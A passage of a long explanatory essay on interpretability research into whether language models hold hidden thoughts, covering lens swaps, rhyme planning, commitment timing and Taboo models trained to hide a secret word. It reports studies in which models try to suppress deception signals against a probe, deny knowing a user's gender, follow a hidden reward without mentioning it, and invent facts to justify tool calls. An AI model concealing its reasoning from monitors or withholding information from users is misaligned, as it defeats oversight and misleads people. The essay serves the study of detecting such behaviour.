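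For a tester, it matters more whether a model can hide a thought than whether it can summon one. The researchers who repeated Lindsey's experiment told two Qwen3 models to give wrong answers on purpose and to suppress any sign of deception in their activations. The instruction to suppress these signs did not lower the score of a probe trained to detect deception. The test covered only one kind of probe and two fairly small models, but it suggests that a model that can control a thought's strength can't necessarily conceal it.

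### From eight legs to six

When a model names a sport, the sport is both its thought and its answer, so the two are hard to tell apart. They are easier to separate when the model has to think of one thing in order to say another. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, but it answers only "8".

Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the model's middle layers. When they swapped it for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 prompts of this kind, swapping the unspoken step made the matching new answer the most likely one 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

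The swap could change the answer directly, without the model using the idea of an ant, if the direction for "spider" already contains some "8" and the direction for "ant" some "6". To check this, the researchers compared swaps of the unspoken step with swaps of the answer, made in different layers. Swaps of the step took effect in earlier layers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This fits the model first identifying the animal and then using it to find the number of legs.

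Nanda considers this comparison good evidence but could not reproduce it in Qwen, where swapping the answer always worked at least as well as swapping the step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that are closely related in the model's activations.

The lens can also follow a calculation with several steps. When Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the answer 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, while replacing 21 with 63 favoured 133 (63 × 2 + 7). In both cases, the model applied the remaining steps to the substituted number. Nanda's team did not manage to repeat the arithmetic experiments on Qwen, possibly because of mistakes in their set-up or because Qwen is a weaker model.

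In these experiments, a specific unspoken content was present and determined what the model said next. This meets Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion for belief. But the prompt determined the content each time. Any competent reader would arrive at the spider, whereas nothing in "think of a number" makes 7 the right answer. The model also needed the spider only for its next word, so it did not have to retain that content between turns.

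### One country, four questions

A hidden commitment has to determine the answers to many different questions, so a single swap should change all of them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by asking a model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, each time making the same replacement of France with China inside the model. The model answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan".

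This example was one of the best cases. The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps for each question, or 192 trials. The swap made the matching answer the most likely one in 76 trials, or 40%. When the researchers removed twice as much of the old word and added twice as much of the new one, this rose to 101 trials, or 53%.

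At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Success largely depended on how strongly the original word appeared in the activations before the swap, which was strongest for countries and weakest for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may do simple calculations with small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions the lens finds for number words may not match the ones the model uses.

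The failure with numbers matters for testing Ben's game this way. If a tester swapped 7 for 4 and the model's answers stayed the same, the model might still have had a 7 in a form the swap did not reach. Before trusting a negative result, the tester should check that the swap works when the instructions openly give the model a number. A country would be a better secret than a number, but an animal would not be a safe choice, because swaps of animals rarely worked.

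### Information that a model has but does not use

A word can also be on the list without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. The table shows the results for one passage.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
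| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared on the lists about equally often in all the tasks, and the pattern was similar for eight passages. The model used its representation of the language to answer questions about it, but not to write in it or to notice a sentence in another language.

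A model can also use information that doesn't appear on the lists. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of how many characters it has used. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared on the lists. When the researchers asked how long the line was, the numbers appeared, and changing a count in the forties to one in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

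So if 7 is not on the lens's list at "Got it", the model may still hold it in another form, or be able to bring it into the J-space when a question requires it. It is also possible for 7 to be on the list but play no part in the model's answers. A tester therefore needs both a reading and a swap, and must try the swap with the kind of question used in the game.

One experiment comes close to testing how a model withholds a word. A sentence hinted at a country, for example at France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name a different country. The researchers then removed "France" from the earlier of the layers where the lists are readable. Over 63 such prompts, the model named the forbidden item about five times as often as before. The same removal hardly affected its ability to name the item when asked to. The model apparently needed a silent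 representation of France to avoid saying "France". A player that denies having 4 because it has 4 might also need a silent representation of 4, and removing it could make the lie fail.

### What the lens can miss or misread

The lens has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so it can show only ideas that fit into a single token. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a version that covers longer words, using passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words. It can show both words in full, but like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the answer too early. Researchers also have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

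The names of the numbers from 1 to 10 and of many sports are short enough for the ordinary lens. Thoughts that are not close to any word, such as the position of a piece on a board or a shade of meaning, are harder to read. If a model has such thoughts, the lens may show nothing or only a few loosely related words. Nanda regards the lens as a useful approximation to the model's working memory that will miss some concepts and produce false positives. The lens's errors should matter more for swaps than for readings, because a swap leaves some of the old concept behind and adds whatever else the new direction contains.

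The lists also do not show how their words fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to the thought that spiders have eight legs, or to a question about whether they do. Chalmers raised the same problem about "kill" and "humans", and it also applies to a 4 on the list after "Is it 4?"

A word can even stand for something the model only imagines. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python instead, "python" rose sharply in the lists. They also used a separate probe that responded to real Python code and did not depend on the word directions. Its output barely changed, so the model had Python in mind without treating the code as Python.

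### Access and experience

When people have a number in mind, they can usually report it, reason with it and choose to act on it. The philosopher Ned Block called this access consciousness, and *J-Space*, an introduction to the lens on the website Hugging Face, notes that the Spanish example fits that description well. People may also experience thinking of the number, and what it is like to have that thought is called phenomenal consciousness.

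The words "global workspace" in the paper's title come from a theory of conscious access in the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes, such as those for vision and movement, work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that they can all draw on. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in a language model, because its contents are few and available for many tasks. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

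The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, welcome the comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They hold that being conscious of something is having it in the workspace, and they expect the puzzle about experience to fade once science has explained access in enough detail. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long disagree in the same collection. They call the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that research on the models' inner workings has produced, but they remain very uncertain about phenomenal consciousness, which they regard as a separate concept from access.

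Dehaene and Naccache also point out that a language model lacks the brain's loops, in which signals circulate and can keep a thought active for as long as a person attends to it. The model processes each token in a single pass through its layers, so it can keep a thought in mind only by using attention to retrieve what it computed at earlier tokens, or by writing the thought down and reading it again.

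Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space contents while Claude models described their own stream of consciousness. The models still wrote fluently, but their descriptions became mechanical and lost most of their language of feeling. The same thing happened when the models described a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space seems to help a model write about anyone's experience, so the change in its descriptions of itself is not evidence that the model had any experience of its own.

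## Answers settled before they are written

A model that answers "Soccer" may have picked soccer only one token earlier. To show that a model picks a word well before writing it, researchers need a task in which that word affects the words before it. Rhyming verse is a good one, because the second line has to lead up to a word that rhymes with the end of the first line.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

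In 2025, Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" in its activations before it began the second line, although they had guessed that it wrote word by word, with little forethought. When they suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model ended the new line with "habit", and when they inserted "green", it ended the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

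If the model is planning, it should also choose the words before the rhyme to suit it. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues used their Jacobian lens to swap "fight" for "light" as the coming rhyme, and earlier words in the line changed too. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that this depends on a model's size. They altered the activations for the rhyme and measured how much of the original line the model still produced before the wording changed. The alteration changed the wording more than ordinary random sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion weights, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, pushed Gemma 2 9B towards a different family of rhymes, and the words leading up to the new rhyme changed as well.

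### Transplanting a rhyme

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families to find out where a model stores its rhyme. Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. These probes did far better than similar probes on ordinary text, which could not usefully predict a token eight places ahead. In the largest model of each family, probes also predicted the rhyme better from the line break than from the first token of the new line.

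They then transplanted activations from one poem to another:

1. Give the model a first line that ends in "fear", and record its activations at one token, either the last word or the line break.
2. Give it the same line ending in "fright", and replace its activations at that token with the recorded ones.
3. Count how often the second line rhymes with "fear".

After one successful transplant at the last word, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows the percentage of second lines that took the transplanted rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer. Each figure is based on 100 lines.

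| Model | Transplant at the last word | Transplant at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. Transplants at the line break redirected at most 7% of lines in the other 13 models. Gemma 3 27B copies the rhyme from the last word to the line break about halfway through its layers, and five attention heads do most of the copying. The other models apparently look back at "fright" when they produce the rhyme.

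The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough. A model might also use the line break even if the transplant fails, because the original rhyme word is still in the text and could override the change. Even in Gemma 3 27B, the transplant changed the sound of the ending, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model had chosen a word, since a line that rhymes with "fright" could end in "night", "light" or "sight". In the same way, a player could have decided that the secret number was odd without having chosen the number.

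*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a broader negative result, based on 8,640 lines written by models from three families. When the researchers inserted a new word into the activations at the line break, the line typically started with that word but still ended in the original rhyme. They could change the rhyme only by intervening just before the model wrote it.

### Prediction, representation and control

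Saying that a model "plans" a rhyme can mean three things. The weakest claim is that an observer can predict the rhyme from the model's activations before the model writes it. A probe might predict "night" from activations that represent only "fright", because the two words are often rhymed in verse. A stronger claim is that the activations represent the coming word itself. The third is that this representation controls what follows, so changing it changes the later text to match.

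The "rabbit" experiment supports all three claims for one couplet. In Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, Ma and Rui could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break but found no evidence that those activations controlled it. If they had used only probes, they would have seen little difference between that model and Gemma 3 27B.

Any plan the model has before it starts the second line must be fixed by the context, so every copy given the same first line would have the same plan.

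### A definition of the moment of commitment

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an exact way to identify when a model decides on an answer. The paper calls it a finite-answer theory because the tester has to list the possible answers in advance.

In their main task, Qwen3-4B has to say whether the sum of four numbers is even. It fills in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of "yes" or "no". At each token before the verdict, the researchers calculate how likely the model would be to continue with each possible verdict. They compare the two with

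δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no).

A δ of 2 means that "yes" is about 7.4 times as likely as "no", so "yes" has 88% of their combined probability. A negative δ means that "no" is more likely.

The model commits at the earliest token where δ favours the model's final answer, is at least 2 in size, and keeps the same sign until the verdict. The lead is the number of tokens from that point to the verdict. Suppose δ is 3, −1, 1, 2.5 and 4 at five successive tokens, and the model then writes "yes". The first value is large enough, but the next one favours "no". The third is too small, so the model commits at the fourth token, with a lead of two.

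The researchers ran the model at temperature 0, so a copy restarted from any point always writes the same remaining text. Restarting it from each point to see how it answers would therefore make every model appear to have committed to its answer at its first token.

The table shows the average results, including those of a second run with stricter control over the format of the answers.

| Task | Tokens until the verdict | Lead | Lead in the stricter run |
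|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| The same task, reworded | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| The same task, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The short leads in the first three tasks are weak evidence of an unexpressed decision, because the model writes "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict. A lead of four tokens may be little more than the distance between that word and the verdict. The comparison task gives stronger evidence. In the main run, the model's preference for the answer it would give, right or wrong, had usually settled within the first few tokens of its reply. In eight cases it settled on a wrong answer, on average 18.6 tokens before the verdict.

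The definition can be applied only in hindsight. In the main task, δ changed sign about four times per reply. A simple rule for detecting commitment, which required δ to be large and to have kept its sign for three tokens, matched the final answer only 52% of the time. In the stricter run, rules tuned to each task were correct about 90% of the time or more.

These results support prediction more than the other two claims. Probes trained and tested on the same task read δ accurately from the activations. When a probe was tested on the reworded task without training on that wording, the correlation fell from about 0.95 to 0.44. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity, this is weak evidence for a single representation of the coming answer. The evidence for control is weaker still. Changing the activations moved δ by at most 0.12 on average, compared with its typical size of about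 2.6, and changed none of the final answers.

### Decisions before reasoning

A model that reasons before answering may already favour an answer when its reasoning starts, so the reasoning might justify a decision instead of producing it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this with two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a tool such as a weather service.

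The researchers trained probes on the activations just before the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would later call a tool. They measured how often a probe scored a random case with a tool call higher than a random case without one. This rate, called the AUROC, was above 90% for both models on both sets of test questions, compared with 50% for guessing. The early predictions also matched predictions made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

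To test whether a model's activations control its decision to call a tool, researchers averaged the activations before tool calls and subtracted the average for cases without a call. They then added this difference to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test questions and whether the difference was added or subtracted. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

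The reasoning changed as well. In one example, a user said "play baby Shark", but Qwen3-4B had only a tool for setting the volume. It normally explained that it couldn't play the song, but when pushed towards calling a tool, it reasoned that setting the volume to 100 was the correct action. For one set of questions, two language models judged how the reasoning had changed when the push made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They agreed in 58 cases, and in 53 of those they found that it had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call.

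This is good evidence that the direction influences both the decision and the reasons the model gives for it. It is less clear that the direction represents a decision. A probe could also do well by detecting whether the prompt contained a suitable tool, and making an unsuitable tool seem suitable might produce the same reversals. The researchers also kept changing the activations while the model was reasoning, so the reversals do not show that its state before the reasoning was enough to determine the outcome. Changing the activations only at the last token before the reasoning would test this better.

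In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied a question with a more obvious right answer. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive because the car needs to be there, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies and driving in 10.

Jo used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to examine Qwen3-8B's activations just before the recommendation in 22 of these replies. When asked whether Qwen3-8B was going to say "walk" or "drive", the second model answered "walk" in 15 cases, compared with only 4 of 23 when it was given activations from unrelated conversations. But it also answered "walk" in five of the six cases where Qwen3-8B was about to recommend driving.

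Jo suggests that the model favours walking by default and that longer reasoning sometimes overrides this late. If so, the readings detected a leaning rather than a settled answer. The second model may also have based its answers on how such conversations usually end. Its answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Even when the activations included those for the written recommendation, it recovered "walk" in only 2 of 16 cases when asked an open question, compared with 11 when the question named both options. The study is too small to establish when the first model's answer became fixed.

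### Choosing between two documents

In another experiment, the answer was much harder to predict before the model began to reply. Assefa and Cho (2026) gave models a question and two documents with conflicting answers, such as 1922 and 1985 for the year of Ireland's independence, in *Hidden Commitment*. The models often gave one answer without mentioning the conflict, so the user could not tell that the model had favoured one document.

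In Qwen3.5 0.8B, activations around the answer indicated which document the model was using, with an AUROC of 0.99. They still indicated the chosen document when the researchers reversed the order of the two documents. Activations at the end of the prompt were a much weaker indicator. The 0.99 result also averages over the answer's own tokens, when the model is already writing the date. The commitment is hidden from the user, who doesn't learn about the conflict, but the experiment gives little evidence that the model chose a document before it started writing.

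There is better evidence that the activations control the choice. Without intervention, Qwen took its answer from the second document in 51.5% of cases. Pushing the activations in one direction raised this share to 74.7%, counting only answers that clearly used one document, and pushing them in the opposite direction lowered it to 32.2%. Pushing them in a random direction made almost no difference. The effect was far smaller in Gemma 3 1B, where pushing the activations changed the chosen document in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction.

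Assefa and Cho could also predict whether the model would mention the conflict, though less accurately. The best predictions came from a later layer, just before the reply began. By changing the activations associated with disclosure, they got Qwen to acknowledge the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where it had ignored an instruction to point out any conflict. A model that keeps a secret number might likewise have separate internal states for the number and for whether to reveal it, so a tester who finds one has not necessarily found the other.

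### How a first answer affects the next

A model's earlier answers can also commit it, because they become part of the text it continues. To measure this, Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gave 22 models pairs of questions about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong wrote the first answer for the model, "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other, and compared its answers to the second question:

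effect = logit P(yes | first answer "Yes") − logit P(yes | first answer "No").

The two conversations differ in one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token. Armstrong subtracted the activations at "No" from those at "Yes" to get a direction for the first answer. Within each model, these directions overlapped heavily across topics. Removing the shared direction left at most 17% of the effect, whereas removing a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-trained models.

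This is strong evidence of control, but the shared direction seems to represent something closer to a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" than to the thought that chess is a sport. Removing it also changed how some models answered single questions. A "Yes" also doesn't always make the next "Yes" more likely. In one version of Qwen3-4B, it did so for 12% of question pairs when the model was answering an opinion survey, but for 81% when the instructions described the model as a helpful assistant.

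In a guessing game, each "No" the model gives could shift its next answer, even if it has no number in mind. This influence occurs in any conversation where one question follows another, but not between the copies in a fork test.

### One line of verse and twenty questions

A model has to keep a rhyme plan for only about eight tokens, and it uses the plan once. The word it has to rhyme with also stays in the text, so a model that lost its plan could make another. When a model is asked to keep a secret number, the text contains no such reminder. Most of Ma and Rui's models could look back at "fright", but a model that had no number when it wrote "Got it" can look back only at the request and its own answers.

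The number of turns may matter less. Activations do not fade with time, so attention can still use those from "Got it" twenty questions later, as long as the conversation stays intact. Gemma 3 27B can store a constraint at one token and use it several tokens later. But to keep a secret, a model would have to retrieve the same number for questions as different as "Is it odd?" and "Is it more than 8?" without writing the number down.

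Copying activations between conversations could test whether a model does this. Suppose that when the user gives up, a model nearly always names 7 if the request was worded one way and 3 if it was worded another. A tester could copy the activations at "Got it" from a conversation with the second wording into one with the first, then ask a range of questions in separate copies of that conversation. If the answers now fitted 3, the activations at "Got it" would be carrying the number and determining the answers. If they still fitted 7, the model might be getting the number from the wording each time, much as most of the models in the rhyme experiment went back to the last word of the first line.

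## A secret word trained into a model: checking the tests against a known answer

If a tester examines the activations at "Got it" and finds no 3, the 3 may not have been there, or the method may have missed it. Researchers can learn how often a method misses by trying it on a model whose secret they already know.

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) made such models by training 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without saying it. Each copy has one secret word, such as "smile", and hints at it in every game. A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), improved the models and used them to compare ways of finding the word.

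### Teaching a model a word it never reads

The training data in the follow-up included 300 conversations per word in which an assistant gave hints and a user guessed wrongly. For "gold", one hint mentioned Olympic victory and wedding rings, and another said that alchemists dreamed of making it from lead. In another 150 examples, the assistant refused to reveal the word. The word never appeared in this text, so the model could learn it only from what the hints had in common.

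Cywiński and colleagues also added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. In an earlier version without it, the models' activations were biased towards the secret word, which made it unrealistically easy to read from them.

To check that the models had learned their words, the researchers asked them to think of any word and give one hint. GPT-4 then rated how clearly each hint pointed to the trained word. The ratings were close to those for hints from the original Gemma when its instructions named the word.

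Unlike a number for a single guessing game, a Taboo model's secret is in its weights, so it is the same in every conversation.

### Readings during hints and refusals

In the main test, a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, had one guess at the secret word. It always saw the user's message and the Taboo model's reply. In some versions it also received information from the Taboo model's activations. The researchers extracted this information by using the logit lens, by comparing the activations directly with the numbers that stand for each word in the vocabulary, or by applying a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept.

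The table shows the percentage of correct guesses, averaged over three secret words. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original Gemma, which had not been trained with a secret word.

| Information added to the message and reply | Hints | Hints, readings from the original Gemma | Direct requests for the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 42 | 1 |
| Logit lens words | 84 | 19 | 4 |
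| Words most similar to the activations | 85 | 30 | 3 |
| Descriptions of features | 62 | 19 | 1 |
| Words most similar to the features | 85 | 9 | 3 |

Guesses based on the hints alone were correct 42% of the time, so not every correct guess in the second column depended on the activations. But adding readings from the original Gemma made the guesses worse, which shows that the improvement came from something the training had added.

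When the user demanded the word, the model usually refused, and the readings did little to reveal it. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using its secret. They also found that training strongly suppresses the English word. The success rate rose to only 4% when they started the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret is:", but it improved notably when they asked for the word in another language.

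The results differed for another set of models, each trained to give advice suited to a woman, or to a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender. When the user asked directly, descriptions of the model's features raised correct guesses of the gender from 50%, which is chance, to 87%. A model can therefore deny knowing something that its activations reveal, as one would expect of a player that has a 4 and denies it.

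### Training a model to translate activations

A list of words does not show how the words fit together, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in sentences. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) told a model to play a character, such as a pirate, and recorded its activations. They then trained a copy of the model to answer questions about the character from these activations. For some examples, they withheld the activations of the instruction so that the copy could not simply read the word "pirate" from them. When the hidden character was one of 25 scientists, the copy identified it correctly 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the full dialogue.

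Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained translators on a wider range of questions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and record its activations at one or more tokens, from layers a quarter, half or three quarters of the way up.
2. Write a question for a copy of the model, with one placeholder token for each recorded activation. If v is the recorded activation and h is the copy's own activation at the placeholder, replace h with h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖. This adds v at the same strength as h, whatever its original size.
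3. Train the copy to give the right answer. Some questions ask about hidden instructions, as in LatentQA. Others ask whether something is true of the text, such as whether its tone is positive, or ask for up to 20 tokens that come before or after the recorded ones.
4. Repeat this for about a million examples.

The training used only the original model, which had no secret word. The researchers then gave the translator activations from Taboo models that had just refused to reveal their secret words, and asked it for the word. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses activations.

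The translator also gives wrong answers with no sign of doubt, because its training did not teach it to express uncertainty. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating its confidence on secret words. When the translator could answer freely, the best method was to sample 20 answers and measure how often they agreed. If the tester can list the possible secrets in advance, as in a game with ten numbers, having the translator score each one works better.

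### From activations to words and back

Training on questions requires researchers to know the right answers, and usually nobody knows everything that an activation represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers by training two copies of a model together. One, the translator, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other, the reconstructor, turns those paragraphs back into an activation. The translator gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructed activation is to the original.

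The researchers measure the round trip with

score = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the average activation, and E stands for averaging. If the squared error is 3 on average, and would be 10 for someone who always guessed h̄, the score is 0.7. After training, the scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic's "rabbit" couplet tests whether the descriptions match something the model uses. The description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, changed related words to match, and put both versions of the description through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at that token changed the rhyme about half the time, for example to "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

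In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but a line in the instructions offered a reward for even ones. Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The descriptions did mention it, and when the researchers edited them to say "penalty" instead of "reward", the same procedure made odd answers more common. The edit didn't include a number, so it did more than push the model towards a particular word.

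However, individual statements in the descriptions are often false. One description, for a text on Korean historical records, named a source that the text did not include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that statements repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true.

The round-trip score is a weak safeguard against such errors. The translator first learns from another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* describes an experiment that replaced these guesses with entirely implausible ones. The resulting translator scored nearly as well as normal ones, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The reconstructor is trained alongside the translator, so it can learn to recover the activation from the translator's statements even when they are false.

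### Whether a description reports the model or the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, raise a more general objection. A translator can answer by reconstructing the text given to the target or by using its own knowledge. Its answer may then be fluent and correct but reveal nothing about the target beyond that text.

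They first examined a common test, which asks, for example, about the currency of a country mentioned in the text. A translator trained by the LatentQA method averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B, and the same model averaged 64% when it saw the text but no activations. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on these reconstructions were about as accurate as the translator's on most of the questions.

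The researchers tested whether a translator could report facts that only the target model had been trained on. They trained target models on biographies of fictional people. In one set, the facts fitted what a person's name might suggest. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts between people. In the last, they invented both the people and the possible answers, including the countries and foods. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The "text only" column is for a model that was given the name but not the activations or the biographies.

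| Question | Typical facts, text only | Typical facts, translator | Shuffled facts, translator | Invented facts, translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 36 | 72 | 3 | 0 |
| Favourite food | 13 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Favourite drink | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Favourite music | 9 | 33 | 6 | 0 |
| Favourite sport | 22 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| Favourite board game | 11 | 42 | 1 | 0 |

The translator did well only when the name gave a clue to the answer. When given activations from a target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. The researchers also taught invented facts to the translator but not to the target, and the translator still answered correctly 12 to 45% of the time. Some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

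These failures may partly be due to the target's activations, since a target can know a fact without representing it clearly when it reads a person's name. After the researchers had taught both models the invented facts, a simple probe trained on the target's activations was right only 18 to 38% of the time, about as often as the translator.

### Evidence that some readings come from the model

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts. The translators had not been trained on the biographies, and the text contained only "My name is" and a name. For the models with public weights, accuracy rose from about 5% without translator training to about 14% with the full training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%. The translators therefore recovered some information that was in neither the text nor their own weights, but not most of it.

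Taboo models allow a cleaner test because several models can process the same text while hiding different words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied translators to twelve models, made by training four base models to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". When the prompts asked for the secret but contained none of these words, the translators produced the model's own word at 12 to 25% of tokens and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. A translator that relied only on the text, or on words it tends to produce anyway, would not show this difference.

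*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found most of the secret words without a translator. It recorded the activations of 21 Taboo models at the fixed formatting tokens before each reply, and those of the original Gemma on the same conversations. It then looked for groups of similar activations that occurred only in the Taboo model, and compared each group's average with the words in the vocabulary. The secret was the closest word for 12 models and among the closest four for 17. The hints alone cannot explain this result, because the original Gemma was given the same hints.

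The objection still applies to many ordinary uses of translators. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that answers from publicly released translators were often too vague to check, and confidently wrong when the question required detail. The translator could have produced many of the apparent successes by paraphrasing nearby text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that this possibility makes translators hard to evaluate, and recommends better training data and activations from several layers at once.

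### Knowledge, a thought or a ban on one word

The "gold" model is disposed to hint at gold even before anyone opens a chat. This resembles standing knowledge, such as a person's knowledge of their own password. The person may think of the password while typing it, but can refuse to reveal it without thinking of it.

The readings suggest a similar difference in Taboo models. The word is usually easy to find while the model is giving hints, which is the best evidence that it becomes active then, as an occurrent thought would. It is much harder to find during refusals. Part of that difference is due to the methods. A translator found the word in 21% of refusals, while the lists of words had helped in almost none, so the word was evidently present during some refusals in a form that the simpler methods missed.

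The model must have learned something about gold as well as a habit of not naming it. The habit alone could not produce hints about wedding rings and alchemists, or explain why asking in another language helps. Training does suppress the word, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that translators applied to Taboo models produce phrases associated with secrecy. But its search list also included "hint" and "guess", so some of the matches may describe the game rather than a ban on the word.

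It is less clear whether the word in the activations produces the hints. Training might instead have taught the model a stock of suitable hints, which make the word appear in the activations as a by-product. A tester could check by replacing "gold" with "silver" in the activations just before a hint. If the model then hinted at second place, the word in the activations would be producing the hints.

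*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes prompts that could help distinguish an active thought from a permanent trace. Some ask a Taboo model to think silently about its word, and others ask it to do unrelated arithmetic. If translators find the word only with the first kind, it is probably active only when relevant. If they also find it during arithmetic, the explanation is uncertain. The paper would take this as a sign that the translator was guessing, whereas a post about the study with the same title treats the arithmetic as a test for a permanent trace. Comparing models with different secrets, as in the "moon", "ship" and "snow" experiment, would show which explanation is right.

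The study's main finding is that a translator made from the Taboo model itself rarely recovered that model's secret word, presumably because the translator had inherited the training not to say the word.

### An untrained model that says "I'm thinking of a word"

Experiments on Taboo models show that existing methods can find a word that a model never says. But these models learned their secret word in training, before the conversation started, so the experiments cannot test whether a model can choose a word during a conversation and then keep it. They also do not show that an ordinary model has a word in mind when it claims to.

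They also show how little a failed reading proves. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has a word or has none, and uses a method that finds 21% of the words that exist and never finds one that doesn't. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the model has a word falls only from 50% to

0.5 × 0.79 / (0.5 × 0.79 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

A word chosen in conversation might be even harder to find than one trained into the model, because hundreds of training examples may leave an unusually clear trace. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets that arise more naturally could be more spread out in the activations.

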